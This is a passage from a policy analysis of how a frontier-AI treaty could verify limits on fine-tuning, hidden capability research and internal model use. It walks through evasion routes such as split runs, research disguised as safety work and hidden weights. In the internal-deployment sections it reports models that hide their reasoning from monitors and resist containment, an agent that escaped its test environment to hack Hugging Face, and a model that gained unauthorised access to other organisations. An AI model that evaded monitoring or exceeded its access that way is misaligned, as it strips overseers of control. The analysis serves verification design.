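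backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov answers in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. For a developer with declared chips, hidden clusters matter less than the share of its known cluster that a breach would take up. A complete training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole reference cluster for 29 days. Compute accounting ought to notice that. A fine-tuning run at the draft's cap needs a thousandth as much.

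Better algorithms also weaken the cap. If they improve threefold each year, as the draft assumes, then two years from now 10^23 FLOP will achieve what takes 9×10^23 today. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about an innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning, because it could arrive suddenly. Steady improvement would give the treaty's members time to lower the cap.

### When does a modification count?

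The draft treaty's post-training cap is the same whatever the size of the model. The European Commission instead uses a relative limit. Under its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

| Original model | One third of its training compute | The draft's cap |
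|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3×10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| A model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 3.3×10^25 | 10^23 |

A high threshold makes sense for the Commission's purpose, which was to avoid burdening thousands of small companies that adapt models for their own use. It would fail badly as a treaty limit, because R1's extra training was about 5 per cent of V3's, far below a third, yet it produced a different class of model. The allowance also grows with the original model's training compute, so the developers with the largest models could do the most unreported training on them. With a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the reference cluster could run for more than nine days before the modification reached the threshold.

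The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer's work on its own model. Under the guidelines, further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This is reasonable in European law, because the provider's existing duties for the model continue to apply. But a treaty that borrowed the rule without changing this would exempt a developer that carries out prohibited fine-tuning on its own model.

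The draft's absolute cap is better suited to general capability, though its effectiveness depends on how the verifier counts training. If the cap applied to each run separately, a developer could do ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced. The verifier would have to track each model through its successive versions and add up all its training since the treaty began.

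Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether the compute used to generate attempts counts toward the cap. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each weight in the model, and learning from it takes about 6. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length at each task and learns from only the best one. For each token in that attempt, it uses about 20 FLOP per weight on generating and 6 on learning. If only the learning counted, the developer could use more than four times the cap and still report a legal run.

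A cap on FLOP cannot deal with fine-tuning that removes safeguards or adds a single ability. Such a run uses about 10^20 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth of the smallest run monitored under the draft, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch students' projects. A treaty would have to ban this training by its purpose or effect, for example by forbidding certain training data or requiring that a model still refuse certain requests after every modification. The verifier would then need to examine data and test models, which is slower and more open to dispute than counting operations.

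### Who would know

For a small, specific change, the developer needs someone who can copy the weights and start a job on the cluster, and someone who can assemble the data. One person might do both. If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the invented figure from the previous section, the verifier has a 3 per cent chance of getting a tip from a group of three, compared with 39 per cent from a group of fifty.

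Raising general capability usually takes more people. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks that can be scored, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands of such environments. But a developer can reuse the tasks it built for permitted training, and the people who write new ones don't have to know which model will train on them. The engineers who keep the cluster running will see the training job, but they have no particular reason to add up its FLOP and may not know whether it has approval.

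More people find out about the fine-tuning when the developer uses the resulting model. Staff who work with it every day will notice that it is better than the declared model, though they may assume that the improvement was legal. But if the developer fine-tuned the model for one dangerous ability, only one person needs to use it.

### What remains afterwards

The software that assigns chips to jobs logs who started each job, when, and on how many chips. A job's size and duration are more useful evidence than its label, which proves little because anyone can call a training run a test. If 1,000 chips were busy for three days, they could have done about 10^23 FLOP, and the developer has to explain what the chips were doing. An administrator can alter the log, but hiding a run would also require consistent changes to related records in other systems, such as those for storage, chip faults and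 each team's share of the budget.

Training data on a forbidden subject are strong evidence of prohibited fine-tuning, but a specialised dataset can be small enough to carry out of the building on a memory stick. Data for general reinforcement learning are much weaker evidence, because permitted training runs use the same mathematics problems.

Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the model partway through training, so that they don't lose the whole run if a chip breaks. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes up about 1.3 terabytes, and the extra information needed to resume training makes it several times larger. The developer can delete the copies afterwards, but the deletion may leave a record, and a 42-minute run might not need checkpoints at all.

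The developer could delete other evidence of prohibited fine-tuning, but it would have to keep the altered weights to benefit from the violation. A verifier could record a hash of every declared model. A hash is a short number calculated from the model's file, and it changes if even one weight changes. An inspector who found a model file whose hash wasn't on record would know that it was not a declared model, though the hash wouldn't show how much the model had been trained or for what purpose.

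An inspector first has to find the altered model, which the developer can keep elsewhere while leaving the declared model untouched in its usual place. Some kinds of fine-tuning don't need a second copy, because the changes fit in a separate file less than a hundredth the size of the model.

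## Hidden research into more capable AI

Hidden research may produce only a better method, which can be a few lines of code that an employee remembers. Prohibited fine-tuning, by contrast, produces altered weights that the developer has to store.

### From an idea to a better model

Capability research usually starts with an idea for changing the training data, the structure of the model or the way training adjusts the weights. A researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. Most ideas fail at this point. If one works, the researcher tries it on a series of larger models, because an improvement can shrink or disappear as models grow. The developer risks using it in a full-sized training run only after these tests.

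Both people and compute limit how fast this goes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a developer puts a tenth of its researchers on a secret project and gives them a hundredth of its former research compute, then by this formula they progress at about 3.5 per cent of the company's old speed. A year of hidden work would achieve about as much as 13 days of open work. The exponents are rough, but hidden research would probably be slow. It would still give the developer a lead over competitors that obey the ban.

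A treaty that limited only compute would leave research into more capable AI legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that compute, data and algorithms all drive AI progress, so capabilities would keep rising through improvements in data and algorithms. Better algorithms would also keep weakening the compute limits, including the post-training cap.

### What past innovations cost

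In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such research has taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. Where he could, he also worked out the capacity of the chips used.

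Half of the 36 took less than 10^21 FLOP, which is a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold and takes the reference cluster 25 seconds. Nine of these took negligible compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Time on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
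| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4×10^19 | 1 second |
| SwiGLU (2020) | A better function inside each layer of the model | 5.6×10^20 | 14 seconds |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation by moving less data | 6.2×10^20 | 16 seconds |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to balance model size against amount of data | 1.05×10^23 | 44 minutes |
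| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9×10^23 | 2.7 hours |
| All 36 together | | 1.5×10^24 | 10 hours |

About half of the innovations also needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of chips, and the draft lets anyone own twice that without declaring it. The estimate of half is less certain, because Barnett has hardware estimates for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP, so they probably ran on larger clusters.

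The published experiments account for only part of the compute used, since researchers rarely report what failed. Suppose the failures and first attempts took nine times as much compute as the published work. The whole list, which covers about a decade of research, would then take 1.5×10^25 FLOP, a little over 1 per cent of what the reference cluster performs in a year.

Barnett finds that the FLOP used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold each year, excluding innovations that used negligible compute. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. One per cent of the reference cluster could perform that much computation in 29 days. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the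 innovations in his list could have been developed with less compute than the amounts he gives.

### Which ideas need large tests?

Barnett mostly counted the compute used for the first paper on each innovation, but confirming that an idea works in large models can take far more. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who said in a 2025 interview that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly.

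Some algorithmic innovations that help large models show little benefit in small ones. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including published estimates for other innovations, the total gain at small scale was still below a hundredfold.

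They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as compute grows. The main one was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of about 350-fold. The other change was the better balance between model size and data in the table above.

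Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would make good algorithms harder to discover as well as to use. Their largest models had only 29 million weights, though, so the 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation. They also left out reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has happened.

The transformer's invention suggests that finding an idea can take little compute even when its full benefit appears only at scale. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, and an eightfold advantage is easy to notice in a small test. A hidden team could find an idea like this, but it couldn't be sure how much the idea would help at scale.

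If the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale, a cap on training compute also makes hidden research less useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so doubling A doubles C however small T is. The extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. After that point, a developer held to a low T would gain nothing from further algorithm research until it obtained more compute.

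The paper also suggests that algorithms may have favoured large scale because researchers had more compute every year. A developer under a treaty would look for methods that are effective below the cap, and past data give little indication of how many such methods exist.

Under the draft treaty, a test above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, so running one in secret would be a second breach. But a developer could still learn a lot from smaller tests. When Meta planned the largest Llama 3 model, it trained a series of small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each and extrapolated from them to a run of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the compute of the biggest test. Barnett estimates that the whole series took 6.6×10^22 FLOP. No single run exceeded the threshold, so a verifier would notice such a series only by adding up the runs. Meta was choosing the size of a familiar kind of model,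 however, and the performance of an unfamiliar algorithm would be harder to predict.

### Ordinary research as cover

AI companies run so many experiments that a few extra ones are hard to pick out. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total compute spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

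Both companies rent most of their chips, but a developer that owned its chips would presumably divide them similarly. The reference cluster is also small compared with OpenAI's computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

A ban on capability research would remove most of this cover, because the remaining research would be mainly about safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July.

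Even the small share of compute used for safety research could easily hide small experiments. If the reference cluster divided its compute as Anthropic does, with 60 per cent going to research and development and 6 per cent of that to safety, 3,600 chips would be doing safety research. Together they would do about 1.2×10^23 FLOP a day, so a hidden series of experiments totalling 10^21 FLOP would take them 12 minutes.

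Larger tests would be harder to hide. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish their compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects that they classify as not advancing capabilities. The projects would be drawn at random, with probability proportional to the compute they use. The 3,600 chips do about 1.7×10^24 FLOP in two weeks, so a project of 10^21 FLOP disguised as safety research has less than a 2 per cent chance of appearing among the 30, while a project of 10^23 FLOP has an 83 per cent chance. The developer would still write the description, so somebody would have to check it against the code.

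### Who would know, and what they would keep

Very small groups have produced some of the innovations on Barnett's list. Shazeer was the only author of the SwiGLU paper, while the paper on AdamW (a widely used training method) had two authors and the transformer paper had eight. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the work (an invented figure), a verifier would have about a 1, 2 or 8 per cent chance of a tip from groups of these sizes. As AI systems take over more of the research, the number of people who need to know will fall further. More people learn about large tests, because the tests take chips from other teams and need engineers to keep them running.

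Researchers need records to compare results, so a search may find notes, code and experiment logs even months later. For this reason, Scher includes search warrants among 28 ways of verifying a research ban. But a team that has finished its work can delete the records and keep the method it developed. The developer could then wait until the treaty lapses, or use the method in a declared training run and hope that nobody recognises it.

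An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in the training code would have to show that it was developed after the ban began, because the developer could claim to have had the idea earlier. Scher suggests keeping a signed ledger of a company's code for later audit. If the ledger started on the treaty's first day and the method wasn't in it, the developer would have a harder time claiming that the work was old.

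### Where permitted research ends

An inspector may see an experiment in full and still not know whether it is a breach, because the same method can make a model both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did both. OpenAI and others developed it partly as safety research, to make models do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

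Research on efficiency is just as hard to classify. LLM.int8(), which is on Barnett's list, is a way of running large models in less memory. Barnett counts it among the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3, but under a treaty that lets companies keep serving their existing models, such work would look harmless because it makes the service cheaper. FlashAttention also makes models cheaper both to run and to train.

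Dean and Larsen would count compute as capabilities compute if the work it is used for has any positive effect on capabilities, even if that work also improves safety. They admit that they can't define the term crisply and that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer a definition that includes too much over one that includes too little. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

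Both proposals are meant to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute used for capability research. Under such a limit, a safety project wrongly counted as capability research would use up some of the company's allowance but could still go ahead. A ban would stop the project and might make the people doing it criminals. Ignoring small experiments is also more dangerous under a ban, because Barnett's list suggests that they can yield major advances. A treaty that bans capability research therefore needs a more exact boundary than these proposals were meant to provide. Scher leaves open where that boundary should be, and the draft treaty leaves the decision to the technical body.

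### Registering research plans

Pre-registration could make the boundary between banned and permitted research matter less. Scher proposes that organisations likely to do banned research submit their plans to the verifier for screening before they start. If the verifier approves a plan that turns out to be banned research, the mistake is the verifier's, but a company that does the research without registering it has broken a clear rule.

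Suppose an inspector finds that a developer has been testing a new way of adjusting weights during training. If developers must register such experiments, the inspector only has to check whether this developer submitted a plan. Otherwise, the developer can call the work efficiency research, and experts may argue for months about whether that is true. Registration also makes it clear to staff that any unregistered experiments they see are violations.

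Registered research plans would have to be specific. A developer that registered "a study of how models learn" could run almost anything under it, so each plan should name the methods, the models and the compute. A team working on safety might also accidentally discover a way to make models much more capable. The rules could require the team to stop and report it, but reporting would hurt an honest team unless the verifier treated such reports leniently.

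Scher acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are hard to predict. American hospitals and drug companies already submit studies on people for advance review, and he thinks automation could make such review much faster for AI research. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. Finding a team that never registers would take other methods, such as automated code review or resident auditors.

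### South Korea's enrichment experiments

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with hidden research at an institute they already knew about. In early 2000 a group of scientists, reportedly 14, used lasers to enrich uranium at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent in a typical weapon. In at least three experiments, the scientists made about 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most.

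South Korea had declared the institute to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but not the experiments. The institute already used lasers to separate isotopes of other elements for peaceful purposes, so the scientists didn't need a secret site. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

The experiments came to light more than four years later, through a new reporting duty. In February 2004 South Korea brought into force an Additional Protocol, which requires a country to also declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material. The government said it learned of the experiments that June, while preparing its first declaration, and it told the agency in August. None of the scientists seems to have reported them to the agency before that. According to press reports at the time, inspectors had already asked to see the laser laboratories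 and been turned away.

A duty to register AI research could work the same way, by making a government ask its developers what they are doing. It would depend on someone inside answering truthfully, as it did in South Korea.

In November 2004 the IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report its uranium enrichment experiments a matter of serious concern. But it didn't refer the country to the UN Security Council, and it noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. The experiments had produced about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium that the agency considers roughly enough for a bomb. The small scale of an experiment could not reassure an AI verifier in the same way, because a developer that learns a better training method from a 25-second experiment can use it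 in a training run of any size.

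## Banned use of a model inside the company

A developer can also break a treaty by using a model it already has, without training anything or looking for a new method. The draft treaty allows such use for models short of superintelligence, but a halt like the one Baker and colleagues describe could forbid it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full account of internal deployment as a policy problem. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. If a treaty banned internal deployment under this definition, a developer could escape the ban by giving the model to one outside customer.

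Later papers use wider definitions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts public models that staff use with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers have the same model.

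### Testing a model and putting it to work

A treaty can't sensibly ban all use of a new model inside the company, because staff have to run the model to find out what it can do. Staff who are testing a model want to learn about it and can discard its output afterwards, whereas staff who put it to work want the output itself, such as a piece of code or a set of training examples.

The most consequential work a model could do inside the company is AI research. Stix and colleagues expect this to produce a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company with the best model uses it to get further ahead. They also worry about a model that covertly pursues its own goals, because research work would give it access to computing resources and the training of later models. Delaney and colleagues add that an employee could misuse or steal the model.

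According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, made them about four times as productive on average. Self-reported gains like this may be too high. But if a banned model did multiply research labour by four, Greenblatt's formula from the previous section implies that progress would be roughly twice as fast. The hidden team in that section would then progress at 7.6 per cent of the company's old speed instead of 3.5 per cent.

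### Why a ban on release doesn't reach it

A ban on release applies when a model reaches people outside the company. Before that, employees use it through internal tools, so customers don't see it and app stores don't review it. If the developer owns its chips, no cloud provider hosts it either.

According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, American policy in June 2026 had a gap in its oversight of models used only inside a company. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before the developer gives them to trusted partners. The scheme covers models that a company plans to deploy externally. It also mentions models under development, but it isn't clear whether the government could test those.

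Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign persons from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This rule did restrict use inside the company, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. But it applied only to those two models, and some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without any such restriction. The institute also points to Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model and whose work the government therefore cannot see.

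A ban on release might even increase internal use. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. A developer that could not sell its best model would also have spare chips, which it could use to run the model for its own staff.

### How far internal models are ahead

AI developers normally deploy models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Delaney and colleagues report that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

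The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and thinks the gap in capabilities has probably been widening. Anthropic's 7-point gap in November, mentioned earlier, is one sign of this lead. That autumn, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

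*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people described the debate to Mills. Some want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Her sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

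The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article isn't evidence of how common these views are. But neither company disputed the basic concern in its reply. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

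No treaty forbids developers from using their models internally, and employees do so every day. A halt on internal deployment would ban this use, so a developer could break the halt just by carrying on as before, whereas prohibited fine-tuning would require it to start a new training run.

### What companies must report

Current laws regulate internal use mainly by requiring companies to plan for its risks and report on them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text on this, according to Delaney and colleagues. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable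 schedule.

Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company mainly has to do what it said it would do. Reports are due only quarterly, so the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement could fall entirely between two of them. Both laws also exclude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so a very capable internal model may not be covered.

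The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that have signed it. It defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models. They must also assess whether the model could automate AI research.

Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. The report would cover the danger of a model misbehaving on its own and the danger of an employee misusing it. For each, the company would discuss whether the model or the employee has the ability, inclination and opportunity to do harm. The company would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion that the model is safe. If a new model undermined the previous report, the company would have 14 days to update it. Regulators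 would receive the details about employees in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could learn from them.

The purpose of such a report is to show that internal use is safe. Several of the proposed disclosures would also help a verifier check whether it is permitted:

| Disclosure | Proposed by | What a verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks that staff give the model | Delaney and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues | Whether any task is outside the permitted ones |
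| Number of people at each level of access | Delaney and colleagues | Whether more people have access than the treaty allows |
| Share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models | Charnock and colleagues | Whether testing could explain the load |
| How long the model works without human steering | Charnock and colleagues | Whether it is carrying out whole projects |
| Spending on inference for AI research, compared with researchers' salaries | Delaney and colleagues | How much of the research AI is doing |
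| Compute used for undisclosed models, perhaps monthly | America First Policy Institute | Whether use is growing during a halt |

The developer supplies all of these figures. A company breaking a halt would presumably omit the banned use, so a verifier would have to compare the report with records the company keeps for other reasons.

### Does the AI Act cover unreleased models?

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but lawyers disagree about whether those duties begin before release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act has a loophole because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that the developer never intends to release might therefore never be subject to these duties.

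*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act could cover a good deal of internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. A system is a model plus the software that lets people use it or lets it act. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the Act's preamble treats the model as being on the market. On this reading, the Act's duties can begin when employees start using the model. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

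Pistillo then considers two exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so it probably exempts early tests. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but the preamble contrasts it with research aimed at products.

To tell exempt research from regulated use under the EU AI Act, Pistillo borrows two criteria from EU chemicals law, the scale of the research and its purpose. A small model that researchers train to study how models work would probably be exempt, but a model that helps train the company's next product probably would not. Pistillo admits the boundary is blurry, because a scientific result may later improve a product, and he treats the whole question as open. A company might also avoid the Act by giving the model only to staff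 outside Europe, since it isn't clear what "in the Union" means for internal use.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

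Others think the Act reaches further. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could begin as early as December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission has also been able to inspect models since August (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

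Even on the broadest reading, the Act would let a company use a model internally as long as it managed the risks. A treaty that bans internal use should say so explicitly. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release, but a developer's lawyers would argue for the narrower meaning. The incidents of 2026 show that a model can do damage during a test, so a treaty that permits testing would need containment rules.

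### What a treaty rule would have to specify

A workable ban has to specify which model it covers, who may use it, what tasks they may give it and how much inference they may run.

If a rule covers only one model, the developer can switch to a slightly different version, as the American export restrictions showed. The America First Policy Institute suggests covering any system that matches or exceeds the company's best on capability tests, whatever its stage of development. Delaney and colleagues would also include versions with weaker safeguards, and models trained in new ways that make their goals harder to check. A halt could cover one named model and everything derived from it, with capability tests to catch models trained separately.

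Stix and colleagues recommend giving users different levels of access based on need. The levels should distinguish between people who can send the model questions, people who can fine-tune it and people who can copy its weights. A rule should also cover other AI systems that call the model automatically, since they could use it far more than any employee.

Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks is a good starting point for the task limit, but it includes evaluating models and doing safety research. Banning every task on the list would stop staff from using the model to find faults in other models, while allowing all safety work would let a developer evade the limit by describing much of its research as safety research.

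Inference is easier to measure. Suppose the model uses 500 billion weights for each token, which takes about 10^12 FLOP. In theory, an H100 doing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second could generate 400 tokens per second, but chips are less efficient at generating text, so assume 100. If an AI agent generates 50 tokens per second, one per cent of the reference cluster, or 1,000 chips, could run 2,000 agents day and night.

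Safety testing needs far fewer tokens than the 2,000 agents, which would use about 260 billion a month. If a full round of tests has 10,000 tasks and uses 100,000 tokens on each, it takes a billion tokens, so a developer that runs ten rounds a month needs 10 billion. A monthly limit of 10 billion tokens would therefore prevent work on the scale of 2,000 agents. But the developer could still run about 77 agents if it did no testing, or about 38 if testing used half the limit.

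### A safety test that turns into work

Suppose the verifier has approved a model for safety testing only. Forty named testers may use it and its derivatives, for up to 10 billion tokens a month, to evaluate the model.

One of the tests measures how well the model writes training code. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting what fraction of software tasks in the company's real codebase a model can solve, so a good test would use real tasks. The model solves one of them better than the engineers had. A tester sends the solution to the training team, which adds it to the code for the company's next permitted model. Soon the engineers are sending the testers problems they want solved, which the testers record as additional tests, and eventually the engineers get their own accounts.

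| What staff do | User limit | Task limit | Inference limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers set coding tasks and delete the answers | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Testers pass a useful answer to the training team | Kept | Disputed | Kept |
| Engineers send problems to the testers | Kept, unless it covers indirect use | Broken | Probably kept |
| Engineers use the model directly | Broken | Broken | Probably broken |

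The model is the approved one throughout, so the limit on models never helps. The breach arguably begins in the second row, when the company first benefits from the model's work. But the tester ran a legitimate test, and the developer could say that nobody gave the model a forbidden task.

The rule would be clearer if it also covered the model's output. It could require all code the model writes during tests to stay in the test environment, so that adding any of it to the training code would be a breach whatever the tester intended. An inspector could then search the training code for the model's recorded answers. This wouldn't stop an engineer from reading an answer and writing new code based on the same idea.

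American state law would probably not treat the early stages as a separate event. SB 53 requires a review before a company uses a frontier model extensively for internal purposes, and a few borrowed solutions don't amount to extensive use. Pistillo reads the AI Act as exempting the first row as testing but covering the last as use for product research. He doesn't settle where between them the exemption would end.

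### Who would know

Far more people would know about a company-wide breach than about prohibited fine-tuning. If a thousand employees use a banned model and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it (the invented figure from earlier sections), a report is almost certain. With the forty testers, the chance of a report is 33 per cent. If five people run many agents instead, it falls to 5 per cent, although the engineers who receive the agents' code might wonder where it came from.

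These figures assume that employees recognise the breach. Many would have used the model before the halt and might think the verifier had approved continued use. A treaty could require the developer to show every user which tasks are permitted. Employees would then know which uses to report, perhaps under whistleblower rules like those in SB 53.

### What remains afterwards

The company's login system normally records who may use each model and when they received access. An inspector can compare this record with the names the verifier approved. The comparison would reveal the engineers' accounts in the last stage of the case, but not that people were sharing an account or that a tester was entering other people's problems into the model.

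Usage logs are stronger evidence, because they can contain the questions and answers themselves. A request to speed up next month's training run is hard to pass off as a safety test. Delaney and colleagues want companies to state whether they log every interaction. Storage costs would not justify deleting the text, since 10 billion tokens take up only about 40 gigabytes. A developer could turn logging off for some accounts, but its logs would then not account for all the work its chips were doing.

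That work may be hard to notice on any one day. The whole testing allowance takes about 28,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.04 per cent of the reference cluster's time, and even the 2,000 agents need 1 per cent. But a developer gains most from internal deployment if it continues for months, which gives the verifier many chances to detect it. If each day's checks had a 2 per cent chance of detecting the use, independently of the other days, the chance of detection over 90 days would be about 84 per cent. A fine-tuning run that finished within a day would have only a 2 per cent chance of being detected.

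A sudden rise in output might also expose the developer. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's figure that its staff each produced eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80 per cent of it. A similar jump during a halt would be suspicious, but improvements to a permitted model could also cause one, so the verifier would have to compare the developer with others that use similar permitted models. The code would stay in the company's codebase, but without the model's logs an inspector would struggle to prove which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

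## False reports about training on declared chips

When a developer misreports training on declared chips, the verifier already knows about the run. It has to check whether the reported figures agree with each other and with records that the developer keeps for its own purposes.

### What a declaration would contain

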